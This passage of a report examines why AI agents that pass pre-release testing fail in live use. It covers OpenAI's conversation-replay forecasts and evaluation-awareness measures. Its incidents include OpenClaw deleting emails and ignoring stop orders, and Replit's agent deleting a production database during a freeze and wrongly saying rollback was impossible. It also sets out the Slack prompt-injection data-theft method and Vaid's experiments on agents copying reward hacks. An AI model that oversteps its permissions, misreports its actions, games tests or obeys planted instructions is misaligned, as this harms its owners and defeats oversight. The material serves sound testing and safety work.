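The method did best on the first row: the rate of lying about tools tripled between the two models, and the replay predicted this almost exactly. It did worst on the last row, calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast, and a guess of no change would have been much closer. If the benefits department had relied on a forecast with that error, it would have expected one failure every three months among its 20,000 monthly claims but would have had seven a month.

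Williams and colleagues also compared their method with "challenging prompts", which OpenAI already used in its safety reports and launch decisions. These are difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. In the 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92 per cent) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54 per cent). These cases come from all three releases, but only from the harmful-content categories that the challenging prompts cover. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were cases where they gave no prediction, because none of the models gave an unsafe answer to the prompts about extremism. Without those three cases, the replay was right in 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7. Across all 27 changes, large and small, the replay was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in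 16.

A figure for large changes is also hard to use before a release, because nobody knows which changes will be large. A department would see a forecast that differed sharply from last month's live rate and have to decide whether to believe it. For GPT-5.4, eight of the 20 forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's live rate by a factor of 1.5 or more, and the live rate moved in the predicted direction in only five of those eight. Williams and colleagues got better results by comparing a simulation of the old model with one of the new, because an error that affects both largely cancels out. The benefits department should likewise replay its claims with both versions of its agent.

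### The registered hypotheses

Williams and colleagues had registered their main hypothesis in advance: the forecasts for GPT-5.4 would be more accurate than the assumption of no change. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the live result. If a forecast gives a behaviour the probability *p*, and the behaviour occurs in *K* of *N* live replies, then:

penalty = −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

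The replay had the lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. To test whether chance could explain the result, the researchers reversed the signs of the 20 differences in penalty in every possible combination, about a million. In 66 per cent of these combinations, the average difference favoured the replay at least as much as the observed one did (*p* = 0.66), so the result does not support the hypothesis.

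Much of the replay's penalty came from fabricated facts. The replay predicted that their rate would halve, but it rose. Without that category, the replay would have had the lower average penalty. The hypothesis still fails, because fabricated facts were the most common of the 20 failure categories, and a department would care a great deal if a forecast got its most common failure wrong.

The second hypothesis was that the replay would predict rates better than the difficult prompts did. It did so in six of nine categories (*p* = 0.047), but the researchers calculated this after correcting an error they had found once they knew the results, and they say it should not count as confirmation. The difficult prompts were also a fairly weak baseline. They do not yield live rates directly, so the researchers estimated live rates from them in each category by fitting a line to just three earlier models.

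The blog post calls the forecasts for GPT-5.4 "pre-registered", while the paper calls them "outcome-blinded", which is more accurate. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a new set on 20 April, when the model was already in live use. The team did not look at the live results until the next day. The published results use the second set, with two later corrections. One was to GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which the team had recorded as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. This error had made the assumption of no change look worse than it was.

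The third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment at a rate of about 3 in 100,000 or more, and the audit of live conversations found none. A behaviour at that rate should turn up about 20 times in 700,000 conversations. The researchers assumed their audit would catch anything that occurred at least ten times, but they have little evidence for this. Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, is the only new misalignment they know of in these releases. They report that the audit would have found it before release, but they checked this afterwards, and the behaviour was fairly common.

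### Why the environment caused the largest errors

A forecast can fail because the old conversations differ from the new ones or because the replay differs from live operation. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own live conversations. The self-replay uses the right conversations, so if its rate differs from the live rate, the environment is at fault. Any further difference between the self-replay and the original forecast comes from the data. The total error is the product of the two:

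forecast / live rate = (forecast / self-replay rate) × (self-replay rate / live rate)

The two errors can partly cancel. If old conversations double a rate and the environment halves it, the forecast looks perfect.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that their software for running the model differed from the software behind ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. Tools were another possible source of error, because a web search may return different results weeks later.

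OpenAI regards this as good news because it expects an environment to be easier to improve than a forecast of what users will write. But the study was a mild test of the data, because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were consecutive models in the same product and only weeks separated the two sets of conversations. If the benefits department opened its agent to a new group of claimants, forecasts based on old claims could have much larger errors.

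The self-replay also leaves the effect of masking unknown. The live model had answered people's original messages, while the replayed model saw them without identifying details. Any change this caused in the model's behaviour would count as an environment error, and the researchers did not measure it separately. They could have measured it by replaying a sample of conversations with and without masking, if privacy rules allowed.

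The age of the data may matter too. While a single model was in use, its misbehaviour rate often varied more from week to week than it changed between successive models. Some of this variation came from OpenAI's changes to the model's standing instructions. The researchers sampled conversations from long periods to get broad coverage, but now think the latest ones might have been a better choice.

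### Whether models recognise a replay

Replayed conversations contain few of the clues that could lead a model to recognise a test and perhaps behave differently. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 5.12 per cent of replayed conversations as evaluations, almost the same as the 5.38 per cent of live ones. For six groups of ordinary evaluations, the figure was at least 98.9 per cent, because they contained obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Most of the live conversations it misclassified came from users trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork.

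The other two measures gave a similar picture:

| Share of samples (%) | Live | Replayed | Ordinary evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as an evaluation when asked | 5.38 | 5.12 | 98.9 to 100 |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018 | 0.007 | 1.2 to 26.8 (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about oversight or grading | 0.12 | 0.076 | 0.84 to 76.0 |

On the second and third measures, the model showed less awareness in replays than in live use. A reply to the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that models tend to think about tests when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, and that a replay without simulated tools has fewer such surprises. If so, the figures are low partly because the replay had too few of them.

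In this experiment, GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations. In an actual forecast, the new model continues a conversation whose earlier replies came from a different model, so the experiment could not show whether the new model would notice the change of style.

More recent work at OpenAI gives another reason to prefer replays to ordinary tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied agents that meet a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable live situations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's real purpose improved its results considerably, and telling it a false purpose made them considerably worse. An artificial test can therefore make an agent look more dangerous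 than it is if the agent misunderstands what the testers want.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying a chat requires only text, but replaying an agent's task also requires responses from its tools, which it may use hundreds of times. The files and services involved may have changed since the original task, and an unreleased agent cannot safely use the live ones. Williams and colleagues had another language model write the tools' responses instead. They tried this with about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex. GPT-5.4 had done the original tasks, and the unreleased GPT-5.5 replayed them.

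Left to itself, the tool simulator was unconvincing. The researchers gave it four aids:

- It had the record of the original task. If the new agent made the same tool call as the old one, it got the same response, including any lost connection or other fault. Such faults are important to reproduce because they often provoke misconduct.
- It had a copy of the code as it stood at the time of the task. The simulator could run the agent's commands there and return the real output, unless a command needed the network.
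- It could search a database of tool calls and responses from other conversations, to see what a given tool's responses usually look like.
- It had read-only access to network services, so it could look up what a request would probably have returned.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5 per cent when it had all four, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

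This is a large improvement, but the simulator and the judge were both GPT-5.4, and a model may be poor at spotting its own mistakes. The researchers had also spent eight rounds improving the simulator's instructions against this judge, though they strengthened the judge too. Even a convincing response can be wrong in a way that affects the agent's next action.

A better sign is that GPT-5.4's misconduct rates when replaying its own tasks were close to its live rates, "just about, within error bars" according to the blog post. The replay also predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. But the study does not report how GPT-5.5 behaved in live use, so it shows that the simulated environment was realistic for a familiar agent but does not test a forecast for a new one.

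The benefits department could adapt all four aids, but would need to be careful with the last. If it replays a claim from March and lets the simulator consult today's payment ledger, the new agent may reject the claim as a duplicate, because the ledger already contains the payment that the old agent ordered. Using a copy of the ledger from the day of the claim would avoid this. The record of the original task is also less helpful if the new agent works differently. For example, if the old agent asked the claimant for a missing payslip and the new one asks the employer, the record contains no reply from the employer.

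### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders cannot repeat most of this because OpenAI's conversations are private. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, when people got free access to older models in return for sharing what they wrote. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations.

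Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The blog post's figure of 1.5 is a median, which very large errors affect less. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That accuracy is high enough to detect a broad pattern but too low to choose between two models on a single kind of failure.

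Replaying old conversations can reveal a fault that the originals could not have shown. In a companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report one such fault, calculator hacking, which GPT-5.1 engaged in about as often on WildChat as in live use. The post covers a larger set than the paper, with five models and 19 categories, so its figures differ somewhat. Across this set, 95 per cent of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate.

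The predictions were much worse for agents. In six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link to work with tools, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task, errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times for the eight misalignment categories, which include those six. The two averages must have been calculated differently, and a few very large errors may explain the higher figure. Still, one would expect poor results from these data, since about two-thirds of the WildChat sample had no more than two user messages and 3 per cent consisted of a single greeting. A benefits department that used public chats to forecast how its agent would handle claims would have the same problem.

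Outsiders also lack access to a model's full reasoning. In the paper, hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. In the companion post, the average rose from 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty rose more, roughly tripling, presumably because a model's doubts are often visible only in its reasoning.

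Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four developers on 10,000 real prompts from WildChat. For the 11 models that appeared in both sets of results, the ranking was almost identical to one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for inventing conversations that might provoke serious misconduct. This may be because a model's ordinary conduct predicts its conduct in serious situations. Or Petri's overall score may also mostly reflect ordinary faults, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about rare and serious ones. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right. A department also could not work out how many failures to expect from a correct ranking alone.

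Transluce, a research organisation, has begun an outside check of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it agreed in November 2026 to spend six weeks examining how well those evaluations capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

### What a replay cannot forecast

Replaying conversations suits the second version of an agent much better than the first. A department launching its first agent has no earlier conversations to replay. It could use old correspondence between officers and claimants, and have the agent write the next letter. These letters would be closer to the agent's work than WildChat is, but claimants may write differently to a machine, and the records would contain none of the agent's tool calls. The department would not know the forecast's error until it had live results for comparison.

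Even a second version creates situations that the old records do not contain. Each replay tests only the new agent's next reply in a conversation that the old agent handled up to that point. Suppose the old agent always checked a claimant's identity before discussing payments, and the new one sometimes forgets. If the department starts the replay where the claimant asks about a payment, the identity check is already in the history, and the new agent appears to act safely. To catch the mistake and see its effects, the department would have to replay the earlier step as well and let the new agent continue from there. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts, but those forecasts were for a chatbot, whose mistakes are less likely to build on each other than those of an agent that pays claims.

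Users also change their behaviour when a system changes. If the new agent answers within seconds, claimants may send five short messages instead of one careful letter, and people who used to telephone may start writing. A new tool or a change in the benefit rules would have similar effects. Past conversations are an especially poor guide when a system can do something its predecessor could not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for very long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in ways the company's existing tests had not captured.

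Some failures are too rare to show up reliably in a replay. In the paper's example, a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a replay of one million. The blog post says the method cannot be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages, which for the benefits department would be one failure in ten months of claims.

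Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations likely to provoke a failure, then reweighting the results to match live traffic. This would help with rare failures in recognisable situations, but not with those that depend on situations missing from the records. OpenAI still uses deliberate attacks and targeted tests for the latter. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

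## Failures that trials miss and live use exposes

In February 2026, an AI agent deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, a director at Meta who works on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), without her approval and continued after she told it to stop. The agent, OpenClaw, is an open-source program that can run commands on its owner's computer and work for long periods unsupervised. Yue had tried it for weeks on what she called a "toy inbox", where it followed her instructions. She then gave it her real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she agreed.

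### How Yue's agent lost its instruction

Yue blamed the size of her real inbox in posts that Willison (2026) reproduces. It set off compaction, which Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains as the compression of a long session once it fills the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. If Yue is right, the failure went like this:

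1. Yue's message entered the session as ordinary text. It contained a task (go through the inbox) and a restriction (wait for approval).
2. The agent searched the inbox, and every result added more text to the same session. The toy inbox had never produced enough to fill the window.
3. The real inbox did fill it, so the software compressed the earlier part of the session to make room.
4. The compressed version left out the restriction, but the agent still had its task.
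5. The agent ran commands to put everything older than 15 February in the trash unless it was on a list to keep, and to repeat this until nothing old remained.

A screenshot Willison describes shows Yue asking at 6.00 p.m. what the agent was doing, then telling it three times in the next three minutes to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and shut down its processes.

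Compaction does not explain why the agent ignored the three messages, because they were new. The software may have held them back until the agent finished its current series of commands, or the agent may have read them and carried on. Another possible cause is a leftover instruction to "be proactive". Yue had deleted every one she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it attempted to delete them. Both rely on Yue's account.

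Her explanation is plausible, and it shows why a long clean record on a small inbox is little evidence of how an agent will handle a large one. Suppose the benefits agent's context window holds 200,000 words and each claim, with its letters, takes up 4,000. Compaction would begin at about the fiftieth claim in a session. If the department ran its 300 masked claims in sessions of 20, the agent would never reach that point, and running 3,000 more in sessions of 20 would not change that. Running all 300 in a single session would trigger at least five compactions.

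A better trial could probably have caught this failure without any real email. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, describes the full inbox as too large for the instructions that had worked in the pilot. A tester could easily imitate that size by generating several thousand dull emails, then state the restriction once at the beginning and look for a delete command after each compaction. The test would need several runs, because compaction may drop the restriction in some runs but not others. If the software lets testers shrink the context window, a small inbox would be enough.

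The same test could compare remedies. After the incident, the agent apologised and wrote the approval rule into its memory file, whose contents survive compaction, according to 3DTested. Some commenters suggested a larger context window, which would only postpone the problem, or a second agent to watch the first. A surer remedy is to withhold permission to delete until the owner has approved a list, because this works even if the agent forgets the rule. The trial should also include an attempt to use the device its owner will be carrying to stop the agent. In the benefits office, an officer who can halt the agent only from one desk may be away when it starts paying the wrong people.

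### Real permissions and lasting damage

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a trial. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing the agent by building an application from plain-language requests, and had declared a freeze on all changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. SFist (2025) adds that Lemkin had told the agent to show him every proposed change first, and that he accused it of inventing reports and user data to hide what it had done.

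The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) presents the deletion as Lemkin's claim, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database while working in development. He wrote that this "should never be possible".

It was possible because nothing reliably separated the two databases. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction and did not remove the agent's access to the live data. The agent later said that it had panicked when its queries came back empty. A language model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence, but this one gives testers a condition to reproduce.

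The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data. He recovered it himself, and The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covered database changes. If he had believed the agent, a temporary loss might have become permanent. A pilot should therefore check both whether the agent causes accidents and what it tells people afterwards.

A tester who tried to reach the live database from the agent's development account could have found the underlying fault in a few minutes. A trial in an isolated copy, with a freeze in force and queries that return nothing, might also have shown that the agent would delete data. Neither test requires real records. Replit's response included automatic separation of development and production databases, improvements to rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Separating the databases gives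 the strongest protection because it does not depend on the agent's choices.

Overly broad access is harder to spot when the agent has a legitimate use for some of it. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) proposes a test in which the tester asks an agent to summarise a contract in one folder and leaves invented records in neighbouring folders that its account can open. The tester also adds misleading file names and an ambiguous request. The agent passes if it asks for approval before going beyond the folder.

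The benefits department could run all these tests on invented claims. It could also delete its copy of the claims database and time how long staff take to restore it. But it can't learn from a copy how many claimants would return a mistaken payment, or how a landlord would react to a letter wrongly saying a tenant's benefit had stopped. Those effects depend on people outside the system, and in live use the department may not be able to reverse them.

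### Officers who stop reading

Human approval is a common safeguard against both of these failures. Dynatrace, a company that sells monitoring software, found in a survey that people check 69 per cent of the decisions that AI agents make. In August 2026, VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked whether organisations would let agents change live systems based on automated tests alone. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 42 per cent of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20 per cent in July. Neither survey measured how carefully people did these reviews.

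Officers reviewing the agent's decisions may read less carefully the better it performs. If it decides 199 claims in 200 correctly, an officer who studies each one will usually find nothing wrong, and an officer who approves each one immediately will get nearly the same results in far less time. At that rate, an agent handling 20,000 claims a month would make 100 mistakes. If officers catch 90 per cent of them in the pilot but only 30 per cent after a year, the number that reach claimants rises from 10 a month to 70, although the agent has not changed.

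There seems to be no well-documented public case of an agent doing harm because staff had stopped reading what they approved, perhaps because logs record that someone clicked "approve" but not whether they read the request first. Yue's case comes closest. She admitted that she had become overconfident because the agent had worked on the toy inbox for weeks. Her mistake was giving the agent wider access, not approving a bad action unread, but the good results had made her less careful in much the same way.

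A pilot does not reproduce officers' working conditions well. Ten officers sharing 300 pilot claims over a month have 30 each. With 20,000 claims in live use, they have 2,000 each, or about 100 every working day, which leaves four and a half minutes per claim if they do nothing else. The department could learn a lot by running part of the pilot at that pace and planting wrong decisions among the right ones. If officers miss half the planted errors on the first day, the department will know before live use begins that their approval is a weak safeguard. If they catch nearly all of them, the department still won't know whether they would do so after months of routine work. Officers in a pilot also know that researchers are watching them and that their decisions on masked claims won't lead to any payments.

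### Claimants and attackers who adapt

People outside the system also change their behaviour once they know how it responds. In *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*, Greg Carlucci, an analyst at the research company Gartner, says some necessary adjustments become clear only when customers use an agent. People who play angry or confused claimants in a pilot cannot show what real claimants will learn from one another.

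Suppose an agent handles 20,000 claims a month, of which 1 per cent mention an imminent eviction, and it wrongly pays 5 per cent of those because it processes them too quickly. It would then make 10 wrong payments a month. If claimants tell one another that the word "eviction" gets a quick answer, such claims might rise to 20 per cent of the caseload, and the agent would make 200 wrong payments a month at the same error rate. A pilot can measure the error rate but not the change in the caseload, because that change is caused by the agent being in use.

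Attackers adapt on purpose. Kota describes an attack that PromptArmor, a security company, demonstrated in 2024 on the AI assistant in Slack, a workplace messaging service. The attacker leaves an instruction in a public channel. When someone else asks the assistant a question, it may retrieve that text along with the person's private messages, follow the instruction, and put private information into a link. Clicking the link would send the information to an address the attacker chose. Slack released a patch and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

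A trial with planted secrets could have caught this attack if the testers had put an instruction in a public message and searched links as well as the assistant's words for the secrets. Kota recommends keeping such a test and repeating it after any change to the model, the search index, the access rules or the way the system displays links.

The test covers only attacks that somebody has already thought of. A real attacker who fails can study the agent's answer and try something else, but the test's 100 hostile letters are fixed. The benefits department could get closer to live conditions by paying experts to attack the pilot for several weeks and revise their methods after each failure. But a few experts cannot try everything in that time that thousands of fraudsters might attempt over several years, and a masked claim offers them no money to steal.

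### Changing data and replaced models

Data can change after a pilot without anyone attacking the system. In the hospital records that Nestor and colleagues studied, a change of record-keeping software made a model much less accurate, though it still received numbers and returned predictions.

The benefits department could have a similar problem if a large employer switched from monthly to four-weekly pay. Each payslip would look normal, but an agent that treated it as a month's income would miss one of the 13 payments in the year and understate the claimant's earnings by about 8 per cent. If the department knows about the change in advance, it can test the agent by altering a few hundred masked payslips. It can also prepare test records for new benefit rates or a redesigned form, but not for changes that nobody has announced.

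Owners often change the system themselves. In another VentureBeat survey, from October 2026, 47 per cent of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a live AI system in the past year while keeping the application around it. Of those replacements, 70 per cent took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36 per cent took more than a month (Marshall, 2026, *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*). Only 13 per cent were almost as simple as changing a setting. Companies often had to rework the application or return to the old model.

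A department that replaces its model every year therefore needs a new pilot every year. It can do this without live operation by repeating the old tests with the new model and comparing the results. Kota suggests listing, for each test, the changes that should prompt staff to rerun it. Without such a list, people under pressure to install a better model may assume the old results still hold.

### When agents copy one another

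A department that needs to handle 20,000 claims a month may run many copies of its agent and let them read one another's work. Testing one copy can then be very misleading. Vaid (2026) found this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports 17 experiments on reward hacking with six leading commercial models and 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in how it works.

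Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular ones, and told them to report any task they could not complete. Honest agents failed the faulty test or reported it, while cheating agents wrote code to produce the wrong answer it expected. In some conditions, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, with automatic labels showing whether the system had accepted it.

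These are the main results for GPT-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used most:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated (%) |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7 |
| An empty team record, and a statement that code passing the tests is accepted | 33 |
| A team record with only honest work | 4 |
| A team record with an accepted cheat | 94 |
| A team record with a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34 |

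The second row shows that it took little to start the cheating. In a follow-up experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading the sentence about acceptance, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence.

The 94 per cent comes from teams in which cheats arose on their own, so it could partly reflect problems that were easy to cheat on. But when Vaid planted the same accepted cheat in other agents' records, 81 of 84 copied it. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell only from 96 to 68 per cent. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, but also that they learn a working method from the record, which would explain why many copied even a rejected cheat.

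Warnings from honest teammates worked much better when they came early. When an unlabelled record contained one cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, compared with 12 after one warning in the team chat and 2 after two warnings. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one programming problem, cheating rose from 11 per cent of agents to 30 per cent within three rounds when the honest agents planted among them stayed silent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating does not always spread.

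Whether an agent copies a cheat also depends on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's models, so knowing the developer doesn't reliably predict how a model will behave. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The experiments therefore don't show how often a first cheat arises in live use, or whether agents would copy a teammate that opened a stranger's file.

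In the benefits office, an automated check might accept any claim with an income figure, and an agent might discover that it can enter zero when a payslip is missing. Suppose each of 50 agents has a 1 per cent chance of discovering this by itself. If their chances are independent:

chance that at least one discovers it = 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

If the other agents then copied the behaviour as readily as those in Vaid's teams did, nearly all of them would soon be doing it. A pilot with a single agent would have a 99 per cent chance of missing the behaviour.

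The remedy is a different trial, which doesn't need real data, since Vaid's experiments used only prepared problems. The department could run 50 agents on masked claims with the shared log they will have in live use, plant an accepted shortcut and see whether it spreads. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes tests the agents cannot see, and that warnings reach the team before the work is accepted. The department could try both measures in the same pilot.

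### How many organisations report such failures

VentureBeat's surveys suggest that systems often pass internal tests and then fail, though the surveys cannot show how often this happens. *The agent evaluation gap* (VentureBeat, 2026) reports the June results from 157 people at organisations with at least 100 employees. Half said that, within the past year, their organisation had launched an agent or another feature based on a language model that passed its internal tests and then caused a failure affecting customers, and a quarter said this had happened more than once. Another 36 per cent reported no such failure, 8 per cent did no testing before launch, and 6 per cent did not track causes well enough to know. Among organisations that did test, about 54 per cent therefore had a failure.

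Plumb reports that in the August survey of 140 people, 61 per cent of those whose organisations test before launch had failures that passed testing and reached customers. Kota's figure for October is 42 per cent of those who test, but it counts all failures that testing missed, and only about half of them reached customers, so the comparable figure would be about 21 per cent. Organisations are unlikely to have improved that much in two months, particularly as the question covers a whole year. Differences in the respondents or the wording are a more likely explanation.

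VentureBeat's survey samples are also self-selected, drawn from its readers and a panel. *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* acknowledges this and discloses that VentureBeat runs a related conference. Even a random sample of 157 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The survey counts an organisation with one failure among 100 launches the same as one whose only launch failed, and the failures range from a wrong answer to a broken workflow. It does not separate autonomous agents from simpler features, or tests on synthetic or masked data from other tests.

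Some failures probably went unreported. In June, only 23 per cent of organisations automatically checked whether their live systems' answers were correct, while 51 per cent monitored only whether the systems were working. The second group's monitoring would miss an agent that responded promptly but wrongly refused a claimant. The surveys are good evidence that passing internal tests doesn't guarantee safe live use, but they don't show how likely a particular agent is to fail.

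### Where each failure can be tested

Apart from rare records missing from the test data, most of these failures have a part that a more demanding trial could expose and a part that appears only in live operation:

| Source of failure | What a larger or rougher trial can test | What needs live operation |
|---|---|---|
| Volume and long histories | Whether a restriction survives when thousands of invented emails or claims fill the context window | Which unplanned mixtures of work build up in one session |
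| Permissions and lasting damage | What the agent's account can reach, whether the agent misuses it, and whether staff can restore a damaged copy | Whether people outside return a wrong payment or act on a wrong letter |
| Approval without reading | How many planted errors officers catch at the live pace | Whether they still catch them after months of routine |
| Claimants and attackers who adapt | Known attacks, angry claimants, and experts who revise their methods after each failure | Attacks nobody has thought of, and changes in what claimants write once they know the agent |
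| Changing data and replaced models | Announced changes to rules and forms, and every new model before its launch | Changes that nobody announced |
| Many agents together | Whether a planted, accepted violation spreads among agents that share a record | How often a first violation arises in ordinary work |

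## How testing continues in live operation

Before the benefits department gives the agent all 20,000 monthly claims, it can learn much of what the masked pilot left out. It can run the agent on real claims without acting on its decisions, have officers approve each decision, or let the agent decide a few claims on its own.

### Five ways to limit a live trial

| Method | What goes in | What the agent may do | What the department can measure | What stays untested |
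|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Today's real claims | Reach decisions that nobody acts on | How often it is right on current claims, and how quickly | What its letters and payments would cause |
| Read-only access | Real claims and live records | Look up records and show officers what it finds | Which records it opens, and how it handles slow or refused lookups | Writing, sending and paying |
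| Proposals for approval | Real claims | Draft a decision that an officer must approve | How often officers correct it, and how many planted errors they catch | What it would do without the officer |
| A small share of cases | For example, a random 1 per cent of claims | Decide and act alone | Real consequences, compared with claims that officers decide | Rare failures, full load, and changes in claimants' behaviour once most of them deal with the agent |
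| Gradual widening of permissions | The claims it already handles | Take one new kind of action at a time | Whether the new permission brings new failures | Permissions it does not have yet |

The small share of claims given to the agent should be chosen at random. If officers pick easy claims for the agent, its results will look too good, and the comparison with claims that officers decide will be unfair.

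IMDA recommends controlling a release by limiting who uses an agent, which tools it has and which systems it can reach. Its example is Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech), which introduced two coding agents in October 2025. At first, GovTech let only its own developers use the agents, restricted them to lower-risk systems and did not connect them to outside tool servers. Meanwhile, it set up central logging and a way to connect to approved servers. GovTech is now extending the agents to other agencies, and will later include contractors, but its own developers get the new connections first. Adding new tools and new groups of users at different times makes it easier to tell which caused a failure.

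### What shadow mode leaves out

If a claim arrives without a payslip, an agent in live use would write to the claimant and read the reply. In shadow mode nobody sends the agent's letter, and the officer handling the same claim might telephone the employer instead. If the agent then continues with the employer's figure, it is using evidence it would not have obtained itself. If it stops at the letter, the department learns that it asked for information but not how it would have handled the reply. Like a replay of old conversations, shadow mode tests the agent one step at a time on a case history shaped by someone else's actions.

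The agent's mistakes also have no effect. If it wrongly orders a £400 payment in March, nobody makes the payment, so the April ledger is correct and the agent never deals with its error. No claimant complains, spends the money or tells a friend how to get the same result.

The agent's decisions can look better than they are if it sees a file after the officer has added evidence. The department should give it each file as it stood when the officer opened it. It should also leave the agent unchanged during the trial. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, which sets out a path for testing medical models, recommends this and suggests also measuring how often patients fall outside the group the model was designed for.

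### Silent trials in hospitals

Hospitals have used shadow mode for some time, usually under the name "silent trial". *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a system's results on old records with its results in such a trial. Some cancer drugs help the immune system attack tumours but can also make it attack healthy organs. The AI system uses several language-model agents to find six of these side effects in doctors' notes and grade their severity.

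The researchers scored it with F₁, which combines precision (the share of reported cases that are real) and recall (the share of real cases that the system reports):

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On 263 old notes, the system scored 0.92 for current side effects and 0.91 for past ones. From May to July 2025 it read 884 new notes shortly after doctors wrote them, without affecting anyone's care. Its scores fell to 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. In 38 per cent of the new notes, its severity grades did not fully match those of human reviewers.

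Part of the fall may come from the scoring. The earlier scores cover only whether a side effect was present, while the later ones also cover its severity, its cause and the doctor's certainty. But the system had scored at least 0.92 for cause and certainty on the old notes, so the fall is probably mostly real. Gallifant and colleagues attribute it to new note templates, a wider range of cases and changes in how doctors write. Testing on the old notes overestimated later performance even though they were genuine records from the same health system. A department that tests its agent on last year's masked claims could also overestimate how well it will perform.

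A silent trial is easier to run when the right answer later becomes known without extra work. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes how researchers at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London hid a model's predictions for 1,052 admissions, then compared them with how long the children stayed. The benefits department has only its officers' decisions for comparison, and some of those are wrong.

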